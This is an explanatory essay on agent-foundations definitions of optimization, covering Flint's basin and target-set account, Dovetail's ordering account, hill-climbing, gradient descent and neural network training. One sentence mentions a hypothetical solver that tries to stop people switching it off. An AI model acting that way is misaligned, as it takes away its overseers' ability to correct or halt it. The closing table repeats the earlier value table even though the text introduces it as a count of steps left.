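# Whether processes that get stuck, or only approach a maximum, count as optimizers

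## Three ways an improvement process can fall short of the best state

Loosely speaking, an optimization process moves something towards better states by some standard. Natural selection raises fitness, a computer program lowers an error, and a ball in a valley loses height. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that tries to define agents and goals mathematically, have proposed several definitions of optimization. These definitions differ in how they classify processes that improve but never reach the best state. Some of these processes stop too early, some get closer forever, and some have no best state within reach or no best state at all.

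### Halting on the lower peak

Take eight states in a row, each with a value, where a higher value is better:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

A hill-climbing program holds one state at a time. It moves to the better neighbouring state if that state has a higher value than the current one, and otherwise halts. If it starts at state 1, it moves to state 2 (value 4) and then to state 3 (value 7). It halts there because the neighbours of state 3 have values 4 and 3, so it never reaches state 7, where the value is 9. It also ends at state 3 if it starts at state 2, 3 or 4, while a start anywhere from 5 to 8 leads to state 7. To get from state 3 to state 7, the program would have to pass through states with values 3 and then 1 before the value began to rise, but it never moves to a state with a lower value.

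A *state* is a full description of a system at one moment, which here means the position that the program holds. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that the system passes through: 1, 2, 3 in the run above. The table contains numbers, but the climber uses only comparisons between them, and so needs no more than a *state ordering*, a ranking of all the states from worse to better, with ties allowed and no claim about how much better. Replace the 9 with 9,000 and every run stays the same. This economy has a price, which Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* makes explicit: an ordering shows whether a trajectory goes up, but to say which of two trajectories optimizes more strongly one typically needs something extra, such as probabilities or utilities. (Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations. Alex Altair, in *About this wiki*, says that he was the only writer of its wiki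 when it began.)

State 3 is a *local maximum* because no allowed single step improves on it, though better states may exist elsewhere. State 7 is the *global maximum* because no state ranks higher. Which states are local maxima depends on which steps the rules allow. If the program can jump up to four places, state 3 is no longer a local maximum, because state 7 is now a neighbour. That is why Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, define a "fitness landscape" as the function that scores the states paired with the structure that makes some of them adjacent.

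The notes for CS50, a Harvard computing course, give a less artificial example. A hill-climbing program moves hospitals among houses and reduces a score, where lower is better, from 17 to 11. An arrangement with a score of 9 exists, but the program stops because every neighbouring arrangement scores at least 11. Minimising a score is the same as maximising its negative, so this is the same kind of trap.

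### Getting closer without arriving

Now suppose the states are the numbers on a line, ranked by how close they are to 0. A process starts at 1 and halves its distance from 0 at every step, moving to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After twenty steps the distance is under a millionth, but after n steps it is 1/2ⁿ, which is never 0. The trajectory *converges* to 0, meaning that for any tolerance, however small, the distance stays below it from some step onwards. Unlike the climber on state 3, this process is never blocked, and every step improves the state.

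*Gradient descent*, the method behind most machine learning, often behaves this way. It computes the slope of a function at the current point and moves downhill by the slope times a fixed step size. For the function x², the slope is 2x, and a step size of 1/4 takes x to x − (1/4)(2x) = x/2, which is the halving above. With a step size of 1/2, the first step lands on 0. With a step size of 1, the point jumps between x and −x forever and never improves. Whether gradient descent approaches the minimum endlessly therefore depends on both the function and the step size.

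In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) gives a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². It starts at 1 with a step size of 0.001. The slope there is −4, so the estimate moves to 1.004. Close to the target, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error, so in exact arithmetic the program would run for ever without a stopping rule. Flint's version stops once the slope's magnitude is below 0.00000001. Its estimate is then very close but not exact, because the square root of two is irrational and no number in the computer's format equals it.

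The *supremum* is the least upper bound of the values that a process can attain, and possibly no state attains it. If we score each state in the halving example as minus its distance from 0, the trajectory has values −1, −1/2, −1/4 and so on, with supremum 0. No state on the trajectory has the value 0, although the point 0 on the line does.

### Never reaching a maximum

On some problems there is nothing to get to. Let the states be 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and let state n have the value 1 − 1/n. A process that moves one state along each time collects 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, always improving, and the supremum is 1. No state has the value 1. (If state n had the value n, there would not even be an upper bound.)

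*On the Complexity of Testing Attainment of the Optimal Value* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2018) gives an example of the same thing for minima, the function y² + (yz − 1)². Both terms are squares, so the total cannot fall below 0. It would equal 0 only if y = 0 and yz = 1, which cannot both hold. If z = 1/y, however, the second term is 0 and the total is y². With y = 0.1 and z = 10 the total is 0.01, and with y = 0.01 and z = 100 it is 0.0001. The greatest lower bound is therefore 0, but no point attains it. Along this route the values converge but the states do not, because z grows without limit.

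A best state can also exist but lie too many steps away. Kaznatcheev and Volgering describe two common failures of local search, which includes hill-climbing. The famous one is getting stuck on the wrong peak, and the other is taking exponentially long to reach any peak, even when there is only one. A construction from the 1970s by Klee and Minty shows how a small problem can require such a long climb. It starts with a set of yes/no variables that has a long route to the peak, and adds one more variable. While the new variable is 0, the climber follows the old route. Flipping it to 1 puts the climber on a reversed copy of the landscape, where the way up is the old route backwards. Each added variable therefore doubles the climb, and with d variables an ascent can visit all 2ᵈ combinations before it reaches the only peak.

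*Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) shows the same exponential growth in steps with much simpler parts. Its landscape has 4n + 1 yes/no variables and contains an ascent of 10·2ⁿ − 9 steps. That is 11 steps with 5 variables and 10,231 with 41. With 241 variables it is about 10¹⁹ steps, so the process does reach the best state, but only after some 365 years at a billion steps a second.

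The length depends heavily on which uphill step the rule picks, though. Cohen and colleagues also prove that on landscapes of this kind, every starting point has an uphill route that reaches a peak (perhaps not the highest) in fewer than three steps per variable, so at most 722 steps for the 241 variables. But Kaznatcheev and Volgering built a landscape with a starting point from which every uphill route is exponentially long, so no rule that takes only uphill steps can reach a peak quickly from there.

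Finally, it may be unknown whether a best state exists. One always exists if the set of states is finite, or if the quantity being improved is a continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Outside these cases, the question can be hard even for polynomials of degree four with no constraints, for which Ahmadi and Zhang prove that deciding whether any point attains the greatest lower bound is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

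Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in a polynomial. They multiply y² + (yz − 1)² by (1 − λ)², and add λ² times a second polynomial that equals 0 exactly when its variables encode a solution of the puzzle. If the puzzle has a solution, setting λ = 1 makes the total exactly 0. If it has none, the total never reaches 0, but setting λ = 0 still lets it come as close as one likes. This polynomial has degree six, and a few extra variables bring it down to four. The lower bound is 0 either way, so deciding whether any point attains it also decides whether the puzzle has a solution. A computer can do this in finite time, so the obstacle is practical. Someone watching a process produce smaller and smaller values on such a function cannot tell from the values alone whether the function has a minimum.

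### What the word "optimizer" names

Whether any of these processes is an optimizer depends first on what the word refers to. Dovetail's *Optimization* notes that the terminology has not settled, and people use the word for at least three things.

"Optimizer" can mean a whole system that improves. Altair calls a system "optimizing" when its trajectory moves up a given ordering of states. Flint defines an "optimizing system" more narrowly, as a closed system that tends to move from a broad set of starting states to a small set of target states despite disturbances.

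"Optimizer" can also mean the part of the system that does the improving. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the obvious candidate and the vase is the thing it works on. Often there is no such part. Flint's example is a tree, which grows towards a certain kind of shape but can't sensibly be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

"Optimizer" can also mean an algorithm that someone runs to solve a stated problem. Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, distinguishes this from a system that pushes its environment in some direction. A solver for linear programs runs an optimization algorithm but doesn't normally push its environment in any direction. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that looks up its actions in a table comes to push its environment steadily in one direction, yet runs no optimization algorithm internally. One commenter objected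 that every algorithm runs on a physical machine and so affects the world anyway. Skalse had already compared a computer that solves linear programs very fast with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The first is harmless and might still be the better solver.

The stuck climber gets a different description under each use. The system as a whole has stopped improving. The rule still works, and would start improving the state again if someone moved the program to state 5. The algorithm has finished and returned state 3, but the solution is state 7.

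### Why there is no agreed definition, and two intuitions about failure

Agent foundations has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. According to Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel that they know one when they see it, but have found it hard to get further than that. Dovetail wants a definition because it thinks the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to strongly optimize its surroundings. The case for that danger so far rests on conceptual arguments, which, according to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, give little precise guidance on how to proceed safely. A formal definition would let researchers prove theorems about optimizing systems in general and apply them to particular AI systems. A definition alone would not let anyone check a given machine, so Dovetail also looks for practical methods of telling whether a system is optimizing, how strongly,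 and for what.

Whatever a system ends up doing, we can declare that outcome to have been its target, and any definition of an optimizer has to deal with this. If we rank state 3 above all the others, for example, the climber stuck there has reached the best state. Dovetail does not regard this as a serious threat, but does expect a good definition to clear it up. In the meantime, we can say that a process fell short only if we fix the ordering independently of where the process stopped.

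Even with the ordering fixed, people disagree about what falling short implies. One intuition is that an optimizer should succeed. According to a reply in the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, things are more optimizer-like the more successfully they converge on a target, from any starting conditions and past any obstacles. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, likewise rates an optimization process by how small a target it hits. The eight-state climber misses the best state from half of its starting points, which counts against it for anyone with this intuition.

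The opposing intuition is that an optimizer that fails is still an optimizer. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, argues this for the related idea of goal-directedness. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would lose consistently to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but Shimi sees no reason to conclude that it is any less directed at winning. Shimi proposes instead to measure how close a system's choices come to those that training on the goal would produce, counting half-trained policies as well as the best ones. *Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) responds to a definition that ignores results altogether. Under that definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score well, and behaviour that maximizes something is not enough. Demski finds this too narrow because it leaves out what he calls control processes, such as thermostats and guided missiles,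 for which effectiveness matters rather than internal workings.

Both intuitions have trouble with extreme cases. If success means reaching the best state, then nothing can succeed on the problem with values 1 − 1/n, and a process that climbs forever does no better than one that never moves. If failure never disqualifies a process, it is hard to rule anything out. Shimi found that if policies are allowed any amount of training, including none, every policy counts as fully aimed at the goal. Shimi tentatively proposed a minimum, perhaps enough training to have updated the value of every state once, but dropped that condition when questioned in the comments and had no good alternative.

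## Defining an optimizer by where it ends up

Flint's definition ties optimization to reaching some set of states, not necessarily the best state. The set may include low peaks as well as high ones, so whether a process that falls short of the maximum counts as an optimizer depends largely on which states we include.

### What the definition requires

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a *target set* of states from any starting state in a larger set, the *basin*. The system must also keep this tendency, with the same target set, when something disturbs it.

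The system is *closed*, meaning that it contains the thing that improves and whatever improves it. Flint wants this so that nobody analyses an inert part on its own. So for a computer running gradient descent, the states are arrangements of the computer's atoms rather than values of x. The basin contains every arrangement in which a working computer is running the algorithm, and the target set contains those in which the right memory cells hold the answer.

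The target set has to be smaller than the basin. The researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it confines water molecules to a small set of positions. Flint takes both the basin and the target set to be all arrangements with the water inside the bottle. The water stays where it was, so the capped bottle does not qualify.

Flint also requires an optimizing system to keep heading for its target when it is perturbed. A satellite doesn't qualify, because if we nudge it, it stays in its new orbit. Rolling billiard balls don't either, because if we move one, they all come to rest somewhere different. A team building a house in a sealed chamber does qualify, because if someone removes a few walls at night, the team puts them back the next day.

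A system does not have to withstand every disturbance to count as an optimizer. Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, which for Flint makes optimization a matter of degree. A ball in a valley recovers from a push but not from being reshaped into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system recover from barriers too, although flipping one sign in the robot's code might send the ball to the highest point instead.

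A review appended to the essay calls the perturbation clause redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system is at a starting state from which it already tends towards the target. This seems right as long as a state fully describes the system. The clause is still useful as a reminder to check how far the basin extends around the system's usual path.

### The square-root program

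Flint's first example is the square-root program from the previous section. He chose it because someone can pause it, overwrite the current estimate and let it continue, and it still heads for the square root of two. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed this way. Flint takes the target to be the square root of two alone, and the basin to be every number that the variable can hold.

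The basin computed from his code is narrower. With a step size of 0.001, gradient descent on (x² − 2)² multiplies the estimate x by 1.008 − 0.004x² at each step. From 5, the factor is 0.908, so the estimate moves to 4.54 and eventually to 1.414. From −5, it moves to −4.54 and ends at minus the square root of two, whose square is also 2. At 0, a local maximum of the function, the slope is 0, so the program halts at once. From 23, the factor is about −1.108, so the estimate moves to −25.5, then to 40.5, and continues to diverge. The boundary between returning and diverging is the square root of 502, about 22.4.

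The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin depends on which target we choose. If the target is the positive root alone, the basin includes the positive starts up to about 15.9, beyond which the first step changes the sign. If the target contains both roots, the basin is larger, stretching from −22.4 to 22.4 except for 0, the points very close to it, and some scattered starts that lead there.

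### A climber stuck on the lower peak

The same choice arises for the eight-state climber, which ends at state 3 (value 7) from states 1 to 4 and at state 7 (value 9) from states 5 to 8. *The ground of optimization* does not discuss hill-climbing programs, but Flint considers a very similar case, a ball in a valley with several low points. He takes all the local minima as the target set, so the ball doesn't have to reach the lowest one, and he accepts that a push may send it to a different one. For gradient descent on a computer, however, he assumes a function with no local minima worse than the global one and makes the global optimum the target. His examples therefore support either choice for the climber. The verdicts below follow from his definition, but he does not state them himself.

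Suppose the target is state 7 alone. The basin is then states 5 to 8, and the climber is an optimizing system for those four starts. A run that begins at state 1 is outside the basin, so under this definition it doesn't count as optimizing towards state 7, even unsuccessfully. The basin cannot be all eight states, because the other four lead elsewhere.

If the target set contains both peaks, the basin includes all eight starts, even those that get stuck on the lower peak. In the discussion of his essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. Here the ratio is two states out of eight, or 1/4. If the program could jump up to four places, all eight starts would end at state 7, and the ratio would be 1/8. By this measure, the original program is the weaker optimizer over the same basin.

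A wider target doesn't always weaken the score. With state 7 as the only target, the ratio is one state out of four, again 1/4. Pooling several peaks gives a ratio between those of the separate peaks, so the pooled score can be stronger than the score of a peak with an unusually narrow basin.

Taking state 3 as the only target would also give a score of 1/4. None of these figures depends on the values 7 and 9. Flint's definition does not order the states, so it does not distinguish a climber that has reached the maximum from one that is stuck.

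The perturbation clause doesn't separate them either. If we push the stuck climber from state 3 to state 2 or 4, it returns in one step, and from state 1 it returns in two. From state 5 it goes to state 7 instead, so it misses the target if the target is state 3 alone, but not if the target is both peaks. This assumes that the climbing rule still applies after the climber halts. Flint's square-root program leaves its loop when it stops, so it doesn't correct the estimate if we overwrite it after that. Gravity, by contrast, keeps acting on a ball after it comes to rest in a valley.

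But if the target set may include every halting place, it is hard to see why billiard balls don't count as an optimizer. Let the target be all arrangements in which the balls lie still, and let the basin include the moving ones. However we disturb the balls, friction brings them back into that set. Flint excludes them because they come to rest in a different arrangement, but a pushed ball in a valley with several low points may do that too. To exclude the billiard balls because "lying still anywhere on the table" is a larger target than a handful of low points, we would need to know how small a target must be. One commenter on the essay argued that, in practice, whether something counts as an optimizer depends mostly on whether the target set seems like a natural class to the observer. That seems about right for the stuck climber, since "all local maxima" sounds natural to anyone who has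 studied search algorithms and the definition gives no other reason to prefer it.

### Does "towards" mean arriving?

Another commenter complained that Flint had not explained what it means to evolve *towards* a target set. Either the system has to reach the set, or we need a measure of distance to tell whether it is getting closer. A process that approaches the set but never reaches it could count as an optimizer only under the second reading.

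Suppose 0 is the only target for the halving process from the previous section, which starts at 1. If "towards" requires arrival, the process is not an optimizing system, because it never reaches 0. If "towards" only means getting nearer at each step, the process qualifies, but the definition becomes far too broad. A process that visits 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on would also qualify, though it never comes within 1 of 0. A better reading is that the system gets, and stays, as close to the target as we like if we wait long enough, which is true of the halving process but not of the second one.

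This third reading fits Flint's text best. He equates his target sets with the attractors of dynamical systems theory, which a system only has to approach. In his gradient-descent example, he also accepts the nearest number the computer can store in place of the true optimum.

We can avoid the question by enlarging the target to include every state within 0.001 of 0. The halving process enters this set at step 10 and never leaves. If we push it out to 0.5, it returns in nine steps. The process therefore satisfies the definition even if "towards" means arriving. Flint's square-root program in effect already has a target like this. Near the root, the slope is about 16 times the error, so the program's stopping rule ends the run within about 0.0000000006 of the root. A run from 1 stops just below the root and a run from 2 just above.

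But the degree of optimization depends on the tolerance, which someone has to choose. If the basin runs from −1 to 1, a tolerance of 0.001 makes the target a thousandth of the basin. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the same process takes 20 steps instead of 10 and looks a thousand times stronger. If the target is a single point, the ratio is 0 for every process that converges, so it can't be used to rank them. A tolerance also hides the difference between converging and hovering, because a process that jumps between 0.0009 and −0.0009 forever stays inside the first target set.

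### Size, wording and heat

The definition requires a target smaller than the basin but does not fix how much smaller, which looks like a loophole in the case of the bottle cap. A commenter imagined a cap that lets water in but not out, in a sealed room, so that all the water in the room eventually ends up in the bottle. If the basin includes only arrangements with the water already inside, the bottle is not an optimizing system, which is also Flint's verdict on a bottle with an ordinary cap, but it becomes one if the basin also includes arrangements with water outside. The sensible reply, which the commenter also suggested, is to consider a basin larger than the target and check whether the system moves from the rest of the basin into the target. A bottle with an ordinary cap still fails this test because it does not draw outside water in.

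The objection is harder to answer if we pad the description of the system. If we add ten yes/no variables to the eight-state climber, all of which reset to 0 at every step, it has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 starting states and still only two end states. The ratio drops from 1 in 4 to 1 in 4,096, although the climber is no better at climbing. The commenter who raised this problem thought we might insist on the simplest description, but expected observers to disagree about which one that is. Flint usually answers borderline cases by saying that optimization comes in degrees. For example, the universe as a whole drifts towards maximum disorder, but almost all of its possible states are already close to that, so he calls it at most an extremely weak optimizing system. Degrees let us compare systems that we describe in the same way, but they don't solve the padding problem.

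*The ground of optimization* also states its definition more than once, and the versions are not equivalent. The summary at the start describes a closed system and a *small* target set. A second version describes "some part of the universe" moving predictably towards a small set. The fullest version, in the section on defining optimization, mentions neither closure nor smallness and requires only that the basin be larger than the target. The climber's two peaks make up a quarter of all its states, which is clearly smaller than the basin but hardly small. The fullest version is the best candidate for the official definition, because Flint's remarks about degrees make sense only if a system whose target is slightly smaller than its basin counts as slightly an optimizer.

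Flint himself raises the objection from physics. If we seal any of his systems in a chamber for long enough, the power runs out, the materials decay and a uniform gas remains, so strictly speaking no closed system stays in a small target set for ever. He doesn't find this very serious, since people describe thermostats as keeping a house warm without mentioning the heat death of the universe. He suggests either assuming an outside power source, though the system is then no longer physically closed, or asking only whether the system tends towards the target up to some time T. For an asymptotic process, we would have to choose T and the tolerance together. After ten steps, for example, the halving process is within 0.001 of its target but not within 0.0001.

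A commenter added that the entropy of a closed system does not fall, so if we count every microscopic arrangement, the system never has fewer possible end states than possible starting states. When the square-root program runs, the range of possible estimates narrows, but the computer also warms the air around it. The target is smaller than the set of starting states only if we describe the system coarsely and leave out the heat. That seems reasonable, but it fits poorly with Flint's insistence on treating the computer as a collection of atoms.

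### Neural networks whose weights keep moving

Neural network training is a good test of the definition because it often doesn't end where textbook theory predicts. The state is the network's *weights*, the numbers it learns. Training lowers the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors. In practice, the program estimates the slope of the loss from a random batch of examples at each step, so the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent. Theorists usually try to prove that the weights approach a *stationary point*, where the slope is zero in every direction.

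In 2021, four researchers trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the large ImageNet collection of photographs. They started with a step size of 0.1 and divided it by ten after every 30 passes through the data. Within each period the loss levelled off, but the size of its slope stayed roughly the same throughout instead of falling to zero.

The researchers then tested whether too little training or measurement error could explain why the slope didn't reach zero. More training made no difference, since a run of 300 passes with a fixed step size of 0.01 showed no clear progress after about the fiftieth. Measurement error didn't explain it either. Estimates of the slope's size fell from 2.68 as the researchers used more images, but the last four were 0.76, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, the final one from about 164,000 images. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. The slope did go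 to zero on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image collection that the network could fit closely, so the finding doesn't extend to every network.

The step size is probably part of the explanation. In a bowl with curvature c, a step size s multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − sc, which shrinks it only if c is below 2/s. Gradient descent on x², whose curvature is 2, therefore jumps between x and −x forever when the step size is 1. The four researchers give a two-variable example, 100 sin(x) sin(y), for which the critical step size is 0.02. At 0.01 the process settles, but at 0.04 it keeps cycling among a few points, and only the average loss over time is steady. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) reports that in neural networks, too, gradient descent cannot settle at stationary points too sharply curved for its step size, yet it still lowers the loss in the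 long run, with ups and downs. The paper suggests that one cause is a lack of sufficiently flat stationary points near the path.

How Flint's definition applies to the ImageNet run depends on the target. If the target is one setting of the weights, or the set of all stationary points, the run does not evolve towards it in any sense we have considered, because the slope stays near 0.7 instead of shrinking. If the target is every setting of the weights whose loss lies within a narrow band around the plateau, the run enters the target and stays there, like the process that hovers between 0.0009 and −0.0009.

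But the band is specific to one step size. When the researchers cut the step size, the loss fell to a new plateau. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough cut will lower the expected loss at the next step. Another of their theorems shows that the average change in loss per step over n steps shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/√n. This guarantees ever slower change, but not that the loss has a limit or that the plateau is a good one.

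A target set also needs a basin, so different starts should lead to the same place. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) suggests this is unlikely for a network's weights, because their long-run averages from two random starts probably won't agree. But certain measurements of the function the network has learned can settle into the same distribution from any start. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) proves that the distribution of the weights themselves eventually concentrates on certain minimizing regions of the loss, which the paper calls ground states, and gives negligible probability to unstable regions. Such a process may still leave its target, so its tendency towards that target depends on how often it is there.

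Researchers already tend to treat low loss, rather than particular weights, as the target. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) follows the weights of a small network as they drift from one pass to the next and the loss drops towards zero. Its test of convergence uses only the loss, which must be below 0.005 both when averaged over up to 100 runs with different random batches and in a further test without random batches.

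The *lowest possible* loss is a much riskier target. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) covers both ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant that adapts its step sizes. For squared errors, when the best prediction depends on the input, it finds a positive probability that training does not converge to the lowest achievable expected error. As with the eight-state climber, if only the best value counts as the target, some runs start outside its basin or leave it by chance.

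Not every point where the slope is zero could serve as a target. At a *saddle point* the slope is zero, but the loss still falls in some direction. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves that, for certain kinds of saddle point, the starts leading to them have zero volume, so a randomly chosen start has no chance of ending there. Such a point has effectively no basin. But a whole region of starts can lead to a local minimum at the bottom of a bowl, so Flint's definition can accept a process stuck there.

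Recent work has not settled whether weights generally converge. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) develops its theory for linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another, but also tests nonlinear networks. In nonlinear networks with three and four layers, the loss (including a penalty for large weights) converged and the sizes of the weight matrices stayed bounded. But weights can stay bounded without converging, as the jump between x and −x shows. *Gradient flow in the kernel learning problem* (2025) lists as a largely open question which conditions would guarantee convergence to a stationary point, even for networks with just two layers.

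## Defining an optimizer by the direction it moves

Flint's definition needs a target set, and most of its difficulty with stuck processes comes from having to choose one. The definition that Altair wrote for Dovetail has no target. An optimizing system is one "whose trajectory is going up a given state ordering". (Altair writes "we" for the group, but Altair also notes that members have their own beliefs.)

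Besides the ordering of states, the definition uses the ordering of moments in time. Dovetail points out that the definition only requires that we can tell which of any two moments came first, so time can run in steps or continuously.

The following results for the eight-state climber are inferred from the wording of Altair's definition and are not Altair's own. The climber that starts at state 1 moves up the ordering by value twice, to state 2 and then state 3, so it is optimizing for those two steps. It then stays at state 3, which does not rank above itself, so it is no longer optimizing. A climber that halts at state 7 stops optimizing for the same reason. Optimization therefore ends both when a climber gets stuck and when it reaches the best state. Under Flint's definition, by contrast, a climber resting on a peak in the target set still belongs to an optimizing system.

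The halving process optimizes forever, since each state is closer to 0 than the last. So does the process 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. The ordering is enough to distinguish them, because the first process eventually passes every state except 0 and the second never passes 1, but the definition doesn't use this difference.

Defining an optimizer by its direction also doesn't require a best state. Altair's *Draft: Inferring minimizers* lists orderings of different shapes. The integers in their usual order have no greatest element. Another ordering keeps 1, 2, 3 and so on in their usual order but places 0 above them all. A process that counts 1, 2, 3 without end moves up both orderings at every step, so it is an optimizer under both, even though the first has no best state and the process never reaches the best state in the second.

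Dovetail lists two measures of strength for such a trajectory: how far up it goes and for how long. Duration alone is a poor guide, because by that measure the ascent of some 10¹⁹ steps described earlier would count as stronger than any rule that reaches a peak of the same landscape in 722 steps.

### Improvement that does not last

The definition concerns what a trajectory is doing at a given time, so a system can be optimizing now but not later. Dovetail reaches the same view by considering *ergodic* systems, where, roughly speaking, almost every trajectory spends time in each region in proportion to that region's share of all the states.

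For example, if we rank the positions of a clock's minute hand by the height of its tip, the hand moves up the ordering from half past until the hour and down it for the next thirty minutes. In the long run it favours no position over any other. Dovetail grants that in some sense optimization is impossible in an ergodic system, because every trajectory eventually spreads out over the states. But the laws governing physical systems are often ergodic, and we still see things that look like optimization all the time. Dovetail concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

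The mathematics behind this is Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which Franks (2017) proves in a few lines in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*. If the state space has finite total size, and the states leading into any region in one step have the same total size as that region, then almost every state in a region returns to it infinitely often. The proof uses the set of starting states that visit the region at step N or later. Increasing N by one gives a set of the same size, because it consists of the states that lead into the previous set in one step. Each set also lies inside the one before, so the states that drop out as N grows have total size zero. A trajectory that leaves a region of bad states will therefore almost certainly return to it.

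The climber can get stuck because its rule merges states, sending both state 2 and state 4 to state 3. Classical mechanics, by contrast, preserves volume in the space of atomic states, so a sealed computer stuck on state 3 would almost certainly leave it after an extremely long time.

### Getting worse in order to get better

The meaning of "going up" is less clear for a trajectory that sometimes goes down. We might require every state to be at least as good as the one before. One critic of the ordinal approach objected that this excludes agents that let the state get slightly worse and later more than make up for it. The requirement is also too lenient, because a process that never moves satisfies it.

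*Simulated annealing*, a standard search method, shows how serious the first problem is. Like hill-climbing, it holds one state at a time. At each step it picks left or right at random, staying put if there is no neighbour on that side. It moves to the neighbour if the neighbour's value is at least as high as the current one. If the neighbour's value is lower by d, it still moves with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls.

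Suppose the program is on state 3 of the eight, with value 7. To reach state 7, it must accept a loss of 4 and then a loss of 2. When these moves come up, it accepts them with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.61 at a temperature of 4, but only 0.0003 and 0.018 at 0.5. But low temperatures also keep the program near high values. If we held the temperature at 1 for a very long time, the program would spend about 82 per cent of its time on state 7 and 11 per cent on state 3. At 0.5, it would spend 98 per cent on state 7. Cooling slowly lets the program cross the dip early and settle later, while cooling too fast can leave it stuck on state 3, like the hill-climber.

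A successful run might move through states 1 to 7 in order, with values 2, 4, 7, 3, 1, 5, 9. Two of its six steps go down, so it fails the "never worse" test. The stuck hill-climber, with values 2, 4, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, passes. The test doesn't measure what people want from an optimizer, because it rejects the run that reaches 9 and accepts the one that stays at 7.

Altair does not use this test. His *Draft: The optimization toolbox* sketches a trajectory that gets worse for a while and then overtakes one that improved steadily, and he counts both as strong optimization over the period shown. He compares the dip to investing and suggests that it could be a sign of an agent, which may accept worse states to reach better ones later. But he ranks each state only by the state itself, so a low state doesn't rank higher for leading to better ones.

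So we have to compare the start and end of a period we choose. The annealing run rises from 2 to 9 over all six steps, but falls from 7 to 5 between the second step and the fifth. Cutting the run into equal blocks doesn't help much. Every three steps, the values are 2, 3 and 9, which rise throughout, but every two steps they are 2, 7, 1 and 9, which include a drop from 7 to 1.

We could instead track the value of the best state found so far, which never falls (2, 4, 7, 7, 7, 7, 9). But by that measure, a program that moves at random also goes up, as long as it keeps finding better states. Comparing the values at the start and end of a stated period seems the least bad option, though the result depends on the period as well as the process.

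### An ordering for every trajectory

The discussion so far assumes that the ordering is given. If any ordering is allowed, the definition excludes almost nothing. Any trajectory that never visits the same state twice goes up at every step if the states it visits later are ranked higher. For example, a program that moves from state 3 to state 4 to state 5, with values 7, 3 and 1, is a perfect optimizer under the ordering that ranks state 5 above state 4 and state 4 above state 3.

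The trick fails only for trajectories that repeat a state, because no state can rank above itself. Examples are gradient descent that jumps forever between x and −x, and any process that has halted. So "no longer optimizing" is the only verdict above that a change of ordering can't overturn, provided the state doesn't include a running clock. If it does, even a halted program moves up the ordering by clock reading.

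The requirement that a single ordering work for every starting state at once is very easy to meet, as Charles Conley showed in a 1978 theorem sometimes called the fundamental theorem of dynamical systems. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) states the theorem for continuous flows on a compact space. A *flow* is a rule that fixes where each state will be after any length of time, forwards or backwards. For regions of ordinary space, *compact* means closed and bounded. Every such flow has a continuous function that never increases along any trajectory and strictly decreases wherever the state is not *chain recurrent*. If we rank lower values of this function as better, every trajectory outside the chain recurrent set always moves to better states.

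A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it by following the flow for a while, jumping a short distance, following the flow again, and so on. This must be possible however short we require the jumps to be and however long we require the system to follow the flow between them.

In the simplest example that Bernardi and colleagues give, the states are the numbers from 0 to π, and state x moves to the right at speed sin x. Only the two end points stay still, and they are the only recurrent states. Everywhere in between, cos x falls at the rate sin² x. Trajectories that start there approach π but never reach it, so they are asymptotic processes. If states with lower cos x are ranked higher, these trajectories move up the ordering forever.

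Conley's general construction starts with *attractors*, sets that draw in everything near them. Each attractor has a matching repeller, the set of states whose trajectories do not approach the attractor. For each state, Conley divides the distance to the attractor by the sum of the distances to the attractor and the repeller. This number may rise for a while along a trajectory, so he replaces it with the highest value it will reach from that point on, which cannot rise. He then averages this value over the future, with less weight on later times, so that it strictly decreases along trajectories from the repeller to the attractor. Finally, he combines the functions for all the attractors in a weighted sum. He thus gets the ordering from where the trajectories go, as in the triviality objection for a single trajectory.

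Another version of the theorem, in *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, covers any continuous function applied over and over, which includes the eight-state climber. For the climber we can write down a suitable function directly, the number of steps left before it halts:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
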